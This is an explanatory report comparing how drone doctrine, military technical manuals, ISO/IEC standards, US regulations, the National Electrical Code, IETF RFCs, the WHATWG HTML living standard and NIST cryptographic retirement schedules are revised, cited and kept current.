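The Army published its third edition of ATP 3-01.81 in May 2025, according to Soldier Systems Daily's *US Army Publishes ATP 3-01.81, Counter-Unmanned Aircraft System (C-UAS) Operations* (2025). Cutting the interval between editions from 76 months to 21 reduces the T/2 term in the lag formula from 38 months to about 10, but the drafting lag may still be long. DVIDS's *Army doctrine writers embrace AI to speed knowledge to the force* (2026), from the US military's media service, describes doctrine writing as traditionally taking years. The Army is now training all the writers in its doctrine directorate to use AI tools. One tool searches hundreds of texts for historical examples, a job that could once take days. An officer who helped plan the programme expected it to speed up publication even if the gains were only "at the margins". Faster drafting does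 not shorten the time needed to get agreement from other offices.

Military organisations got around much of this delay by publishing drone guidance outside the numbered series. In 2025 the U.S. Army issued a handbook on managing airspace crowded with small drones. The handbook described SUAS, its abbreviation for small drones, as "not yet doctrinal", although the services already used it widely. That June the schools of the 1st Marine Division published a 90-page handbook for a new ten-day drone course. They said they would rewrite it often and that it filled gaps in other references, according to Military Times' *The Marines now have an official drone-fighting handbook* (2025).

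The pace of publication increased in 2026. The Army's chief information officer issued interim cybersecurity rules for small drones on February 5, according to ExecutiveGov's *Army CIO Issues Interim Cybersecurity Guidance for Small UAS* (2026). Joint Interagency Task Force 401, the Pentagon's lead organisation for countering drones, published a guide on operations and privacy on March 9 and a longer handbook, *Small Drones, Big Problems*, on July 8, according to Siegel's *Pentagon's New Drone Handbook Uses Iran War as Real-World Proof of Concept* (2026). MeriTalk's *DOD Drone Task Force Releases Counter-Drone Handbook* reported that the handbook includes lessons from the Middle East and Europe. The task force also produced a pocket guide that turns higher-level doctrine into repeatable procedures, according to Unmanned Airspace's *US task force publishes counter-UAS tactical reference guide*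 (2026).

Units still have to learn what the guidance contains. Homeland Security News Wire's *Is the U.S. Army Backing Off on Drones?* reports that about 3,500 American soldiers trained in Germany in April and May 2026 against a force that included Ukrainian drone operators, who outperformed their American counterparts. This is only weak evidence against the manuals, because the Ukrainians had four years of combat practice that no text could replace. The article also reports that the Army is phasing out a specialised drone unit it had set up less than a year earlier. If the Army cuts units like this one, new guidance could take longer to reach the field, even if it is published quickly.

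### Stacked supplements

A supplement that corrects one paragraph is quick to issue because reviewers only have to check that paragraph, and it can reach users before the rest of the manual is revised. But each supplement is another document to read alongside the manual. A mechanic whose paper manual has five supplements in front of the title page must check each one for changes to the paragraph they are using.

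The U.S. Air Force limits supplements for this reason. Offices may not issue a supplement to a supplement. They can issue a *cumulative* supplement, which replaces all the active ones and repeats any of their content that the manual doesn't yet include. Where possible, they must use a *rapid action change* instead of an interim supplement. A rapid action change meets the same deadlines, but gives users of the electronic manual a complete, corrected file. Paper users print the changed pages and swap them in.

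The drone handbooks have no such rules. A sergeant might have the May 2025 edition of ATP 3-01.81 as well as the Army's airspace handbook and the task force's pocket guide. The Army's numbering shows which edition of the ATP is in force, but not what to do if the pocket guide recommends something different.

Expiry dates can clear a stack of supplements, but they suit some corrections better than others. If the supplement for the jack lapsed after 40 days and the Air Force was late in changing the manual, the old instruction to release the pressure first would apply again. The Air Force therefore keeps interim supplements in force until someone incorporates, replaces or rescinds them, "no matter how long the period". The 40-day limit applies to the office that updates the manual. If the office misses it, users keep the extra sheet but stay safe.

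Expiry works better for temporary instructions. If the U.S. Air Force limits an aircraft's speed until mechanics have inspected its wings, the supplement that sets the limit can stay active until the inspections are complete or for 30 months, whichever is shorter. The inspection order, called a *time compliance technical order*, has a deadline for the work and a date on which the order ends. The Air Force manages these orders under a separate technical order, TO 00-5-15.

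### Unequal copies

Frequent corrections also make users more likely to hold different versions. If the network connection fails on July 1, the Air Force treats any device that synchronised between June 24 and July 1 as current until the connection returns. If a correction came out on June 28, two mechanics at the same base could have different instructions for the same job, and both would officially be up to date. If something other than the network prevents an update, a commander can allow up to 30 days. On deployments longer than 60 days, devices and paper manuals need routine updates only every 60 days, although the Air Force sends safety supplements and rapid action changes for paper manuals by the fastest means available.

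Sometimes the Air Force accepts an older text to keep copies consistent. If an update affects both a manual and its checklist, the distribution office holds the update until it has both parts, because a new checklist with an old manual could be worse than two old documents that match. Similarly, a librarian who receives Change 3 before Change 2 has to wait for Change 2 before filing Change 3.

Copies outside the system are harder to control. A mechanic can print part of a manual to avoid stopping work, but must mark it with an expiry date no more than six months away. If the unit uses the printout for long, someone has to check every seven days that it is still current. The public can download some manuals from an Air Force website, but the U.S. Air Force's *WR-ALC Publicly-releasable Technical Orders* warns readers to treat the site only as a back-up source.

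## International standards and the laws that cite them

ISO and IEC publish voluntary standards on subjects from screw threads to information security. Committees of experts write them, and national standards bodies vote on them. Nobody has to follow a standard until a contract or law cites it. The wording of the citation determines whether users have to keep up with later editions.

### From proposal to publication

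A national body can propose a new standard to the committee responsible for the subject. Under the 2026 edition of the ISO/IEC directives, which took effect on October 5, the proposal then goes through six stages.

| Stage | What happens | Time limit in weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Committee members vote on whether to start | 12, or 8 if the chair shortens the vote |
| Preparatory | A working group writes a draft | None |
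| Committee | National bodies comment until the chair sees consensus | 8 to 16 for comments, 4 to compile them, 16 to finish the text |
| Enquiry | All national bodies vote on the draft | 12 for the vote, 16 to finish the text |
| Approval | All national bodies vote on the final draft | 12 to send it out, 6 for the vote |
| Publication | The central office corrects errors and publishes | 6 |

If the committee needs only one eight-week round of comments, the time limits from the start of the committee stage to publication add up to 80 weeks. National bodies spend 26 of those weeks commenting or voting. The chair can skip the committee stage if the working group already agrees, and a draft that passes the enquiry vote without technical changes can go straight to publication. Together these shortcuts save 46 weeks.

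Consensus means that no important group maintains its opposition on a substantial issue. It doesn't require unanimity, and the chair decides whether the committee has reached it. In the later votes, a draft passes if two-thirds of the committee's participating members vote in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against.

The directives also set an overall deadline. The central office automatically cancels a project that hasn't reached the enquiry stage within 30 months or the approval stage within 36. ISO (2026) told its committees in a circular that this single limit replaces several development tracks. *ISO/IEC Directives Part1 2026年版の改訂ポイント* (濱岡, 2026), a briefing for the Japanese Standards Association, says a committee working on an international standard can get one extension of up to 12 months, up from nine under the old rules. A project that uses all the time allowed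 will publish almost three and a half years after it starts, or almost four and a half with the extension. The Pentagon's timeline for policy documents is shorter, but an office that overruns it doesn't automatically lose its draft.

Comments that miss the enquiry vote on a draft ISO standard can be too late, even if the final draft has not gone out. The central office passes them to the committee for its next review of the standard, which can be five years away for a first edition. If a national body learns something important just after the vote closes, ISO could therefore publish the standard up to 40 weeks later without that information.

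Committees can publish sooner if they accept a document with less standing. For a subject that is still developing, they can issue a Technical Specification after a single eight-week vote, and two such specifications can offer competing solutions. The central office can publish a Publicly Available Specification, which lasts at most six years, after an eight-week vote that requires only a simple majority.

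### Confirm, revise or withdraw

Until 2026, ISO put each standard through a *systematic review* at least every five years. National bodies voted on whether to confirm, revise or withdraw it, and the committee then decided. The new rules replace this review with a stability date, which the committee chooses based on the subject's maturity and the changes it expects. At the start of each year, the central office sends national bodies a list of the documents with stability dates in that year.

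The first review still comes within five years, but later ones can be much further apart. A standard published in 2020 would have been due for review by 2025, 2030 and 2035 under the old system, but a committee that confirmed it in 2025 for the full 12 years could now wait until 2037 for the next review. The committee can bring the date forward or start a revision at any time, but somebody has to notice that the text is out of date and volunteer to fix it.

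The changeover may also leave almost seven months in which no scheduled reviews begin. Reviews already under way will continue, but according to 濱岡, ISO will start no new systematic reviews after October 5, 2026. ISO plans to apply stability dates from May 1, 2027, and has promised guidance that could fill the gap.

When a committee decides to revise a standard, it starts a new project with a 36-month limit, and the existing edition stays in force until the new one appears. If a committee finds after five years that its standard is outdated, users could still be working with it three and a half years later. ISO/IEC committees can answer urgent questions more quickly through a *clarification*, which the responsible group has to provide within four weeks of accepting the question. But a clarification can't change any requirement, so it helps only when the text is unclear.

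### How long technology standards last

Review dates show how long a standard may go unexamined, but committees can replace it sooner. Economists have measured actual lifetimes with *survival analysis*, a method from medical statistics that can include patients still alive when a study ends or, here, standards still in force. In *Factors Influencing the Lifetime of Telecommunication and Information Technology Standards*, Blind (2008) found that lifetimes get shorter as technology changes faster and also vary by country. Blind advised standards bodies to fit their maintenance to each technology and its market while harmonising their procedures internationally. Eighteen years later, the new stability dates follow the first part of that advice.

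*Essential Patents and Standard Dynamics* (Baron, Blind and Pohlmann, 2011) tracked 6,296 information and communication technology standards from ISO, IEC and other formal bodies. These bodies issued 18,476 versions of the standards between 1990 and 2006, or about three per standard. The study followed them until 2010 and recorded 50,883 yearly observations, an average of 2.8 years per version.

The true average lifetime was longer than measured, because the study stopped counting in 2010, when some versions were still in force. But those versions had already lasted about four years or more, so an average below three years means that many others lasted much less. Committees in this field evidently replaced many versions before a five-year review was due, and the review cycle mainly catches standards that nobody is working on.

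A new version of a standard can still rest on the technology of the first. Baron and colleagues distinguished upgrades, which add to an existing standard, from replacements by a different standard, which can remove old components. They found that standards with *essential patents*, which anyone who implements the standard necessarily infringes, were more likely to be upgraded and less likely to be replaced. They concluded that patent owners invest in upgrades partly to keep a standard that earns them licence fees. They compared the patented standards with similar unpatented ones, but acknowledged that commercially important standards might attract both patents and upgrades.

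Replacing standards too often can also force companies to redesign products to stay compatible with everyone else, and it makes them less likely to build on a standard they expect to disappear.

### Citing a standard with and without its year

Standards cite other standards, so a revision of one can affect many others. In an invented example, Standard A sets requirements for bicycle helmets and relies on Standard B for testing the chin strap. Clause 5 of the 2019 edition, B:2019, requires the laboratory to pull on the strap with a force of 500 newtons. In 2025 the committee responsible for B publishes B:2025, which raises the force to 600 newtons, moves the test to clause 6 and uses clause 5 for labelling the samples.

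| How A cites the test | Before B:2025 | After B:2025 |
|---|---|---|
| "B:2019" | 500 newtons | 500 newtons |
| "B" | 500 newtons | 600 newtons |
| "B, clause 5" | 500 newtons | Instructions for labelling samples |

With the undated reference, a helmet that passed the week before B:2025 came out might now fail. An undated reference therefore suits A only if its committee is willing to accept whatever B's committee decides later. An undated reference to a clause is the worst option because it can end up pointing to the wrong subject. Part 2 of the ISO/IEC directives requires a year in references to specific clauses, and Part 1 includes one when it refers readers to clause 28.6 of "Part 2:2021" for graphical symbols.

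Keeping dated references current takes work. To replace the reference to B:2019 with one to B:2025, the helmet committee needs an amendment, which goes through the same drafting and voting stages as a revision, although the rest of the standard stays closed to comments. If A cited ten standards by year and each had a new edition every ten years, one reference would become outdated every year on average. ISO/IEC allow only two amendments, so the third update would require a new edition of A.

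If a government requires helmets to meet "A:2020", the law fixes the edition of A but not necessarily the editions of the standards that A cites. If A:2020 cites B, which contains the strength test, without a year, a 2025 revision of B changes the test that helmets must pass without any decision by lawmakers. To find out whether a law is fixed, a reader has to check the references inside the standard it cites.

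### When a law cites one edition

US federal agencies often write private standards into their rules through *incorporation by reference*, which gives a cited text the force of law without reprinting it. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2018), the collection of permanent federal rules, this covers only the edition that the Director of the Federal Register approved, not later revisions. All such references are therefore dated, and the Code requires the agency to give the title, date, edition, author, publisher and identification number. The agency must also say where people can examine and obtain a copy.

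The Code of Federal Regulations' *When will the Director approve a publication?* (2014) gives the director 20 working days to reply once the agency has filed the publication and a written request and met the requirements. The Code's *How does an agency change or remove an approved incorporation?* (2022) requires another approval and a published notice to move to a newer edition. The agency's own rulemaking, in which it proposes the change, collects public comments and answers them, usually takes longer than the approval.

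Some agencies have skipped these steps. In a Federal Register notice, officials who oversaw the approvals reported that early editions of the Code contained many references to superseded texts, even though the agencies enforced later ones. Anyone who followed the printed rule could therefore have been complying with the wrong edition of a standard. The officials thought the best remedy was to withdraw every existing approval and make agencies apply again, much as the Pentagon's 1994 reform forced offices to justify their military standards.

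### Forklifts and the 1969 standard

Citations in workplace safety rules can last a long time. When Congress passed the Occupational Safety and Health Act in 1970, it gave the Labor Department two years to adopt existing industry standards without the usual public comment. The new Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) used this power in 1971 to add hundreds of them to its rules. After the two years ended, OSHA could add or change a standard only through full rulemaking, so it could update the standards only much more slowly than it had adopted them.

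One of those rules requires new forklifts to meet the design requirements of the industry standard ANSI B56.1-1969. OSHA proposed an update in February 2022, when the citation was over 50 years old. By then the industry had revised the standard many times. For example, the 1993 edition, unlike the 1969 edition, required common sit-down forklifts to have a seat belt or something else to hold the driver in place if the truck tips over.

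OSHA has policies that reduce the problems caused by citing outdated standards. It enforces the use of forklift seat belts through employers' general legal duty to protect workers from recognised hazards. It also doesn't penalise employers for following a newer industry standard instead of the cited one, as long as the newer one protects workers at least as well. These policies help careful companies, but an employer who reads only the rule won't learn about them.

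OSHA can also update references through a *direct final rule*, which takes effect without a separate proposal unless someone submits a significant objection. In 2012 it used one to update its hard hat rules, including a construction rule that cited a 1969 standard. This works for uncontroversial changes, but changes to forklift design rules may draw objections because they affect what manufacturers have to build.

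### Should the law update itself?

Citing "the latest edition" of a standard would remove most of the work of updating regulations when standards are revised. US agencies can't do this, partly because people have to be able to find out what the law requires and comment before it changes. A standards committee doesn't have to notify everyone its standard affects, and many standards are copyrighted texts that companies have to buy.

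The other objection is that a private committee would be changing the law. Its members answer to their employers or to a national standards body, not to voters, and some sell products that a new requirement would make compulsory. Baron and colleagues identified almost 700 formal standards for which companies had declared at least one essential patent. If a law automatically followed one of these standards, the patent owners could help write a legal requirement to use their own inventions.

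Supporters of automatic updating can reply that a fixed citation doesn't keep private committees out of the law. An agency that incorporates a standard usually accepts a committee's text, and the public gets a say only on whether to adopt it. Fixed citations can also make the law harder to understand when inspectors enforce newer editions, and harder to obey when manufacturers have stopped building to the cited edition. Committees also have safeguards, including public comment periods in many countries and voting thresholds that stop one company from pushing a change through.

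Congress has at least once let a law follow a privately published standard as it changes. Under federal drug law, a medicine sold under a name in the *United States Pharmacopeia*, a privately published book of drug standards, must meet the book's tests for strength, quality and purity or state on its label how it differs. The law refers to the official pharmacopeia and any supplement to it, so new tests apply without a new act of Congress. This works for drug testing because few people outside the industry object to changes in laboratory methods, but it would be harder to defend for a standard that requires every homeowner to buy a particular device.

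The European Union's product safety laws set general goals, and the European Commission publishes a list of specific editions of European standards. A product that follows a listed edition is presumed to meet the goals that the standard covers, but the manufacturer may also show compliance another way. The Commission can therefore replace an edition on the list without amending the law. This approach depends on the standards being ready in time, and the European standards for AI are late.

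### The National Electrical Code

US states and cities make the *National Electrical Code* law, but they adopt new editions at different speeds. The National Fire Protection Association (NFPA), a private non-profit, publishes an edition every three years. The 2023 edition came out in 2022 and the 2026 edition in 2025. In early 2025 most states enforced the 2020 or 2023 edition, several were still on 2017, and Indiana applied the 2008 edition to commercial buildings. Arizona and Missouri leave the choice to local governments.

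States can adopt the same edition of the National Electrical Code years apart. Massachusetts put the 2023 edition into force in February 2023, about five months after publication. California updates its own code every three years, and its electrical rules have been based on the 2023 edition since January 1, 2026. That was 40 months after publication, and the 2026 edition was already on sale.

The lag formula, D + A + T/2, gives the average age of the evidence behind each state's rules. Editions come out every 36 months (T). The NFPA closes public comments about a year before it publishes, so 12 months is a reasonable estimate for the drafting lag (D). If each state keeps adopting at its current speed, the average is 35 months for Massachusetts (12 + 5 + 18) and 70 for California (12 + 40 + 18). Publishing the code every year would shorten California's average by only 12 months, because most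 of the delay is the 40 months the state takes to adopt an edition.

The NFPA issues *tentative interim amendments* for problems that can't wait three years. Three-quarters of the responsible panel must agree that an amendment is technically sound, and three-quarters must agree that it is urgent. The amendment applies only to the edition it names. The NFPA then puts it through the full public process as a proposal for the next edition. Each state's law determines whether the amendment has legal force, so two states that use the same edition can have different rules.

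Slow adoption can also shorten a temporary exemption. The NFPA's 2020 National Electrical Code required outdoor outlets at homes, including those for air conditioners, to have a device that cuts the power when current leaks. Some air conditioners kept tripping these devices, so the 2023 edition exempted approved heating and cooling equipment until September 1, 2026, to give manufacturers time to solve the problem. A state that adopted the 2023 edition soon after publication got more than three years of relief, while one that adopted it unchanged in January 2026 got eight months.

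A state could also cite the latest edition but delay its legal effect. If each new edition became law 12 months after publication unless the legislature or a state agency objected, the average age would be 42 months, much closer to Massachusetts's than to California's. The delay would give officials a year to reject requirements they disagreed with and electricians a year to learn the new rules. But without an objection, the new edition would become law even if no state official had read it.

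## Fixed and living documents in internet standards

When a browser opens a bank's website, it relies on standards from two bodies. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an open association of network engineers, specifies how the browser and the bank's server encrypt their messages, and never alters a standard after publishing it. The page is written in HTML, a standard that the Web Hypertext Application Technology Working Group (WHATWG) maintains as a living document. Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla run the WHATWG, and its editors change the text whenever they find something to fix.

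### How the IETF replaces a text it can't edit

The IETF publishes its standards in a numbered series called RFCs (Requests for Comments). Each RFC gets a new number, and its wording never changes after publication, even to correct mistakes. A citation by RFC number is therefore always a dated reference. Readers can report mistakes to the RFC Editor, which publishes the series and lists the reports as *errata* on a separate page. Errata can't change what the IETF agreed, so a substantive change needs a new RFC.

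A new RFC's header names the older RFCs it affects. "Obsoletes: 8446" means it replaces RFC 8446. "Updates: 5705" means RFC 5705 stays in force, but its readers should also know about the new text. Because the text of a published RFC doesn't change, the RFC Editor can add "Obsoleted by" or "Updated by" only to the older RFC's web page and the index. Someone reading a copy saved earlier won't see these notices.

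The "Updates" header on an RFC is harder to interpret than "Obsoletes". The IETF's steering group, the IESG, drafted a statement because of "considerable confusion" about it. Authors had used the header for essential bug fixes, optional extensions and background information. Under the draft statement, it would only alert readers to the newer RFC and would not by itself change the older one's requirements. The older instructions for authors described both headers, but according to *draft-wilde-updating-rfcs*, a proposal on the same problem, the current style guide does not.

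A reader who finds three "Updated by" entries on an RFC has to open all three newer RFCs to learn whether any requirement has changed. If one of them replaces a paragraph, the reader has to apply the replacement mentally, because the IETF doesn't publish a merged text. The US Air Force, by contrast, has its librarians swap the page. Preparing *Header Field Registry Maintenance* (2026), a proposal to correct the official list of email header fields, included recording the "Updates" headers across the entire RFC series and combining them with a second check to find every document that still governs a field.

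Unfinished texts, called Internet-Drafts, expire after six months unless their authors post a new version. *RFC Style Guide* (Flanagan and Ginoza, 2017), for instance, was a draft dated March 10 with an expiry date of September 11. The IETF keeps expired drafts available but marks them as inactive, and it suspends the deadline while it considers a draft for publication. Unlike the Pentagon's policy documents, drafts can safely expire automatically because nobody should be relying on them.

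### Replacing a TLS document and retiring a TLS version

Transport Layer Security (TLS) is the protocol that encrypts web traffic. The IETF has published four versions of it, and the main RFCs are:

| RFC | Published | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| 2246 | January 1999 | Defined TLS 1.0 |
| 4346 | April 2006 | Defined TLS 1.1 and obsoleted RFC 2246 |
| 5246 | August 2008 | Defined TLS 1.2 and obsoleted RFC 4346 |
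| 8446 | August 2018 | Defined TLS 1.3 and obsoleted RFC 5246 |
| 8996 | March 2021 | Deprecated TLS 1.0 and 1.1 |
| 9846 | July 2026 | Revised the text of TLS 1.3 and obsoleted RFC 8446 |

Obsoleting an RFC replaces a document, but people can go on using the protocol it describes. RFC 2246, which defines TLS 1.0, became obsolete in 2006, yet TLS 1.0 was still the usual choice on the web several years later. The main browsers didn't turn on TLS 1.2 by default until 2013 or early 2014, about five years after it became available in August 2008. A browser and a server use a version that both support, so either side could put off upgrading without losing connections.

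In October 2018, two months after TLS 1.3 came out, Google reported that only 0.5 percent of Chrome's encrypted connections used TLS 1.0 or 1.1, and Mozilla reported about 1.2 percent for Firefox. Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla announced that they would drop both versions in early 2020. Mozilla did so in March 2020 but soon turned them back on because some government websites with COVID-19 information still needed them.

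The IETF formally deprecated TLS 1.0 and 1.1 with RFC 8996 in March 2021, more than 22 years after RFC 2246 defined TLS 1.0. Browser makers had mostly dropped the old versions by then, but server operators were slower. Surveys of popular websites in 2024 still found that roughly a quarter accepted TLS 1.0, although few visitors' browsers would have used it. RFC 8996 also "updates" more than 80 other RFCs that relied on the old versions, including the 2002 standard for setting up internet phone calls. The text of that standard is unchanged, so an engineer learns of the ban only by following the link on its web page. The encryption algorithms used in TLS are retired on separate schedules.

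### The 2026 revision of TLS 1.3

RFC 9846, *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3* (Rescorla, 2026), replaced RFC 8446 but kept the protocol's version number. Rescorla describes it as a minor, backward-compatible update. It forbids falling back to TLS 1.0 or 1.1, limits how many times the two ends may ask each other to change keys, and corrects a formal definition that had wrongly ruled out an empty list. The IETF took almost eight years to correct that definition in the standard itself. Contracts that cite RFC 8446 by number still refer to the text with the error.

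The process was slow even though the revision was uncontroversial. According to the IETF's log of the draft, *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3* (2025), the working group's call for comments was in March 2023, the final public comment period ended on November 1, 2024, and the steering group approved the text in August 2025. The last check before publication, called AUTH48 after the 48 hours that authors nominally have to approve the edited text, began on December 16, 2025 and lasted almost seven months. The RFC Editor's *RFC-to-be 9846 (draft-ietf-tls-rfc8446bis)* (2025) records reminders, questions about capital letters, trouble with the diagrams and a small late change to the content. The RFC came out on July 11, 2026, 20 months after public comments closed. Sixteen days later it had an errata tag, according to the IETF's log of the published text (2026).

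These delays probably did little harm. Many programmers had already built TLS 1.3 into their software, the revision mostly clarified it, and the drafts were public. A 20-month drafting lag would matter more if users had to wait for the final text before acting.

Even the people who wrote and edited RFC 9846 had trouble with the "Updates" and "Obsoletes" headers. During the steering group's review in May 2025, Mohamed Boucadair and Ketan Talaulikar noted that RFC 8446 had already obsoleted several RFCs on the draft's list. The RFC Editor later asked why the draft listed RFC 8422, on elliptic-curve encryption, as both updated and obsolete. In the version under final review, the header listed RFC 7627 and RFC 8422 as updated. The publication notice, RFC Editor's *RFC 9846 on The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3* (2026), lists both as obsolete. It also lists RFC 5246 as obsolete,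 although RFC 8446 had already obsoleted it.

A programmer who maintains a TLS 1.2 server needs at least five documents, three of which are marked obsolete. The IETF hasn't deprecated TLS 1.2, but RFC 5246, which defines it, is marked obsolete. So are RFC 7627, which strengthens how the two ends derive their shared secret, and RFC 8422. Some newer requirements for TLS 1.2 are in RFC 9846, a document about TLS 1.3. Advice on secure settings is in another RFC, the IETF's *Recommendations for Secure Use of Transport Layer Security (TLS)* (2022), which obsoletes one RFC and updates two more.

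The IETF keeps one part of TLS editable. The code numbers for algorithms and options are in online registries, and the office that runs them updated the entries two days after RFC 9846 appeared. In December 2025, *IANA Registry Updates for TLS and DTLS* (RFC 9847) added a "D" for "discouraged" to the registries' column of recommendations (RFC Editor, 2025). A programmer can now see such a warning in a list without comparing several RFCs.

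### Two versions of HTML

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), a membership organisation for web standards, used to publish HTML in numbered editions. In 2004 people from Apple, Mozilla and the browser maker Opera formed the WHATWG to develop HTML separately. The two groups later worked together on what became HTML5, and for a time Ian Hickson edited both texts. In 2011 the WHATWG dropped the "5" and called its text a living standard. The W3C went on to publish HTML5 in 2014, HTML 5.1 in 2016 and HTML 5.2 in 2017.

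W3C published editions faster than ISO or the Pentagon did, but the browser makers were still ahead of it. They had already adopted drafts of HTML5 by the time W3C completed it, according to Linux Pro Magazine's *HTML5 Gets Promoted to a Standard*. W3C's *Changes* (2018), which lists the changes in the draft of HTML 5.3, includes one that matches what Firefox and Chrome's engine already did to block a type of attack. The engineers of Servo, another browser engine, preferred WHATWG texts to W3C ones in their written rule for linking to standards, *Specification Links*.

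Hickson argued for a living text in a post that circulated on a W3C mailing list in 2012, with a reply from Carr (2012), an engineer at Intel. If the publisher of a standard fixes a bug in it, the text is no more static than a living one. If the publisher leaves the bug, browser makers who follow the text faithfully will build browsers that fail on real pages. Hickson argued that HTML 4's bugs had been left in place, so anyone building a working browser had to break the written rules in ways that engineers passed on by word of mouth. In response to the fear that a living text could change arbitrarily, he said that editors could add features, change those that nobody had fully implemented, and fix errors, but couldn't redesign what browsers already did.

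The Air Force's 48-hour supplements show that numbered editions can also be corrected quickly, so Hickson's argument is really against publishers who neglect them. The eight-year-old error in RFC 8446 suggests that such neglect is common, although TLS programmers could consult the errata in the meantime.

Carr objected because of patents. Companies in a W3C group promised to license their relevant patents free of charge, and their lawyers had to know what that promise covered. They couldn't reread the standard every time an editor changed it, so W3C froze the text at set stages to let companies review it and exclude particular patents. Carr thought that without these fixed points, companies would stop making broad promises.

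In a 2013 exchange, Daniel Glazman, who ran a web software company, described customers in banking and car manufacturing who needed a text that stayed frozen and testable for 12 to 24 months. W3C had just removed the hgroup element from its version of HTML while the WHATWG kept it, so his company had to choose which version to follow. Van Kesteren (2013), a WHATWG editor, replied that such customers really wanted to freeze a browser, which no standard could do for them. He called W3C's finished editions a "fiction" with glaring holes. He was right that hgroup was a problem only because there were two texts, but a tester still needs a fixed text to record which rules a product passed.

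### The 2019 agreement

By 2019 the WHATWG had adopted a patent policy, which removed one obstacle to cooperation. Under the agreement of May 28 that year (W3C, 2019), the WHATWG develops HTML and the DOM standard, which defines how programs read and change a page. W3C stopped work on HTML 5.3 and DOM 4.1. W3C can instead endorse the WHATWG's *Review Drafts*, frozen copies published about every six months. Either side can leave with nine months' notice. An update (W3C, 2021) extended the arrangement to other standards, including Fetch, which covers how browsers request data.

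Companies that take part in a WHATWG standard have 45 days after each Review Draft to exclude a patent, which gives their lawyers the fixed point that Carr wanted. WHATWG's *Workstream Policy* tells editors to leave out of these drafts any text that is still under discussion or has drawn a formal objection. Each draft must also carry a notice that directs developers to the living text for current corrections.

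The WHATWG also saves a dated copy of a standard, called a *commit snapshot*, at a permanent address each time an editor changes it. It does this partly to meet a need of browser engineers. Niwa, who works on Apple's browser engine, explained on a W3C mailing list that engineers cite a standard when they change code, and that if the standard is then rewritten, nobody reading the code five or ten years later can tell which rule they were following. With a snapshot, an engineer can link to the exact wording and later compare it with the current text.

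| Version of the text | When it appears | Check before publication | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Living standard | After each edit | Tests and support from browser makers for changes in behaviour | Building browsers |
| Commit snapshot | After each edit | None beyond those for the edit | Finding the wording on a past date |
| Review Draft | About every six months | Editor removes disputed text | Patent review |
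| W3C Recommendation | Yearly, as planned | Review by W3C's members | Formal endorsement |

W3C said in the agreement that it expected to endorse a Review Draft at least once every 12 months, but it didn't commit to doing so. It endorsed its first HTML draft on January 28, 2021, when the text was already a year old. As of July 2026, W3C's *HTML publication history* showed no later endorsement, so the newest HTML text with W3C's approval was six and a half years old. The charter of the group that prepares endorsements expired in December 2024, and W3C's *HTML Working Group* lists the group as "active but expired". Browser makers have little reason to press for another endorsement because they use the living text.

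W3C has since given its groups a way to combine the two approaches. Under the rules summarised in *Candidate Recommendation and Living Specs*, a group can publish drafts as often as it likes between formal snapshots. Only the snapshots require wide review and start the patent process. The group should issue a snapshot within 24 months of accepting a change.

### What a snapshot can't freeze

Suppose a bank hires a company in 2026 to build a payment page that conforms to the HTML standard, and the page stops working in 2029. If the contract cites a commit snapshot, a court can establish exactly which version of the standard the company had to follow, and compare it with later versions to see whether the rules changed. A living standard can therefore be cited precisely. But customers will be using 2029 browsers, whose makers follow the living standard, so the page can satisfy the contract and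 still fail. The bank would do better to require the company to keep the page working in current browsers, and to use the snapshot only to settle which rules applied to the original work.

A snapshot also preserves whatever state the text was in that day. Niwa pointed out that editors often reorganise a standard and leave definitions or references that point to nothing. Nobody checks each snapshot for consistency, and no committee approves it. Review Drafts have more standing but can omit disputed text that browsers already follow.

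Corrections are another weak point of the WHATWG's frozen copies. The WHATWG doesn't publish errata for them, since it expects to fix mistakes in the living text. Under the 2019 agreement, W3C keeps an errata page for urgent problems in texts it has endorsed. Someone relying on any other frozen copy would have to search the record of later edits to learn that a rule was wrong, while a reader of an RFC can check its errata page.

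Fixed documents can also depend on living ones. Under the agreement, other W3C standards must make undated references to the living version of HTML. RFC 9846 also makes an undated reference to Fetch, but its reference list adds a link to a snapshot of one commit, so readers can find both the current rules and the ones Rescorla saw.

Living texts don't guarantee quick adoption either. WHATWG's *Improving interoperability* (2017) describes a 2007 change to how browsers write out preformatted text. Opera adopted it in 2012 and Firefox in 2016, but Firefox's engineers found that it broke existing pages and reversed it. The living text had been wrong for nine years, and nobody had noticed because most browser makers hadn't tried to follow it. In another case, editors removed two features that browsers had ignored for a decade, then learned that the developers of Apple's engine had just added them.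 According to van Kesteren's *Working mode*, the WHATWG now requires tests and support from browser makers before making a change. This slows each edit but makes browser makers more likely to adopt it.

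## Cryptographic standards and their retirement dates

NIST, the US standards agency, sets retirement dates for the encryption algorithms used in TLS and other systems. The dates apply to federal agencies, but many companies and foreign governments follow them too. A repair manual usually goes out of date gradually, but an encryption algorithm can stay sound for decades and then become unsafe within days if somebody finds a better attack. NIST tries to retire algorithms before that happens by announcing, often years in advance, when agencies must stop using them.

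### Deprecated, disallowed and legacy use

NIST usually retires an algorithm in stages. As Encryption Consulting's *NIST IR 8547 and SP 800-131A* explains, the NIST publication SP 800-131A gives the approval status of specific algorithms and key lengths. It also gives the dates when that status changes.

| Status | Protecting new data | Reading or checking old data |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | Yes | Yes |
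| Deprecated | Yes, but the user accepts some risk | Yes |
| Disallowed | No | Only if NIST also permits legacy use |
| Legacy use | No | Yes, but the user accepts some risk |

Data owners have to assess the risk of a deprecated algorithm and decide whether to keep using it, according to Help Net Security's *NIST starts the countdown to retire quantum-vulnerable encryption* (2026).

Triple DES, which applies the older DES cipher three times, went through these stages. In 2019 NIST deprecated encryption with its strongest form until the end of 2023 and disallowed it after that. Suppose a pensions office had encrypted its files with Triple DES since 2015. In 2022 it could still encrypt new files this way if a responsible official accepted the risk. From January 1, 2024 it needed another cipher for new files but could still decrypt the old ones, which NIST calls legacy use. If NIST had disallowed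 decryption too, the office would have had to re-encrypt its whole archive before the cut-off. The Pentagon makes a similar distinction when it declares a standard inactive for new design but keeps it for spare parts.

### DES, 1977 to 2005

NIST's predecessor, the National Bureau of Standards, adopted the Data Encryption Standard (DES) in January 1977 and promised to review it every five years. Critics said from the start that the key was too short. That June, the cryptographers Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman estimated that a machine costing $20 million could find a DES key in about a day.

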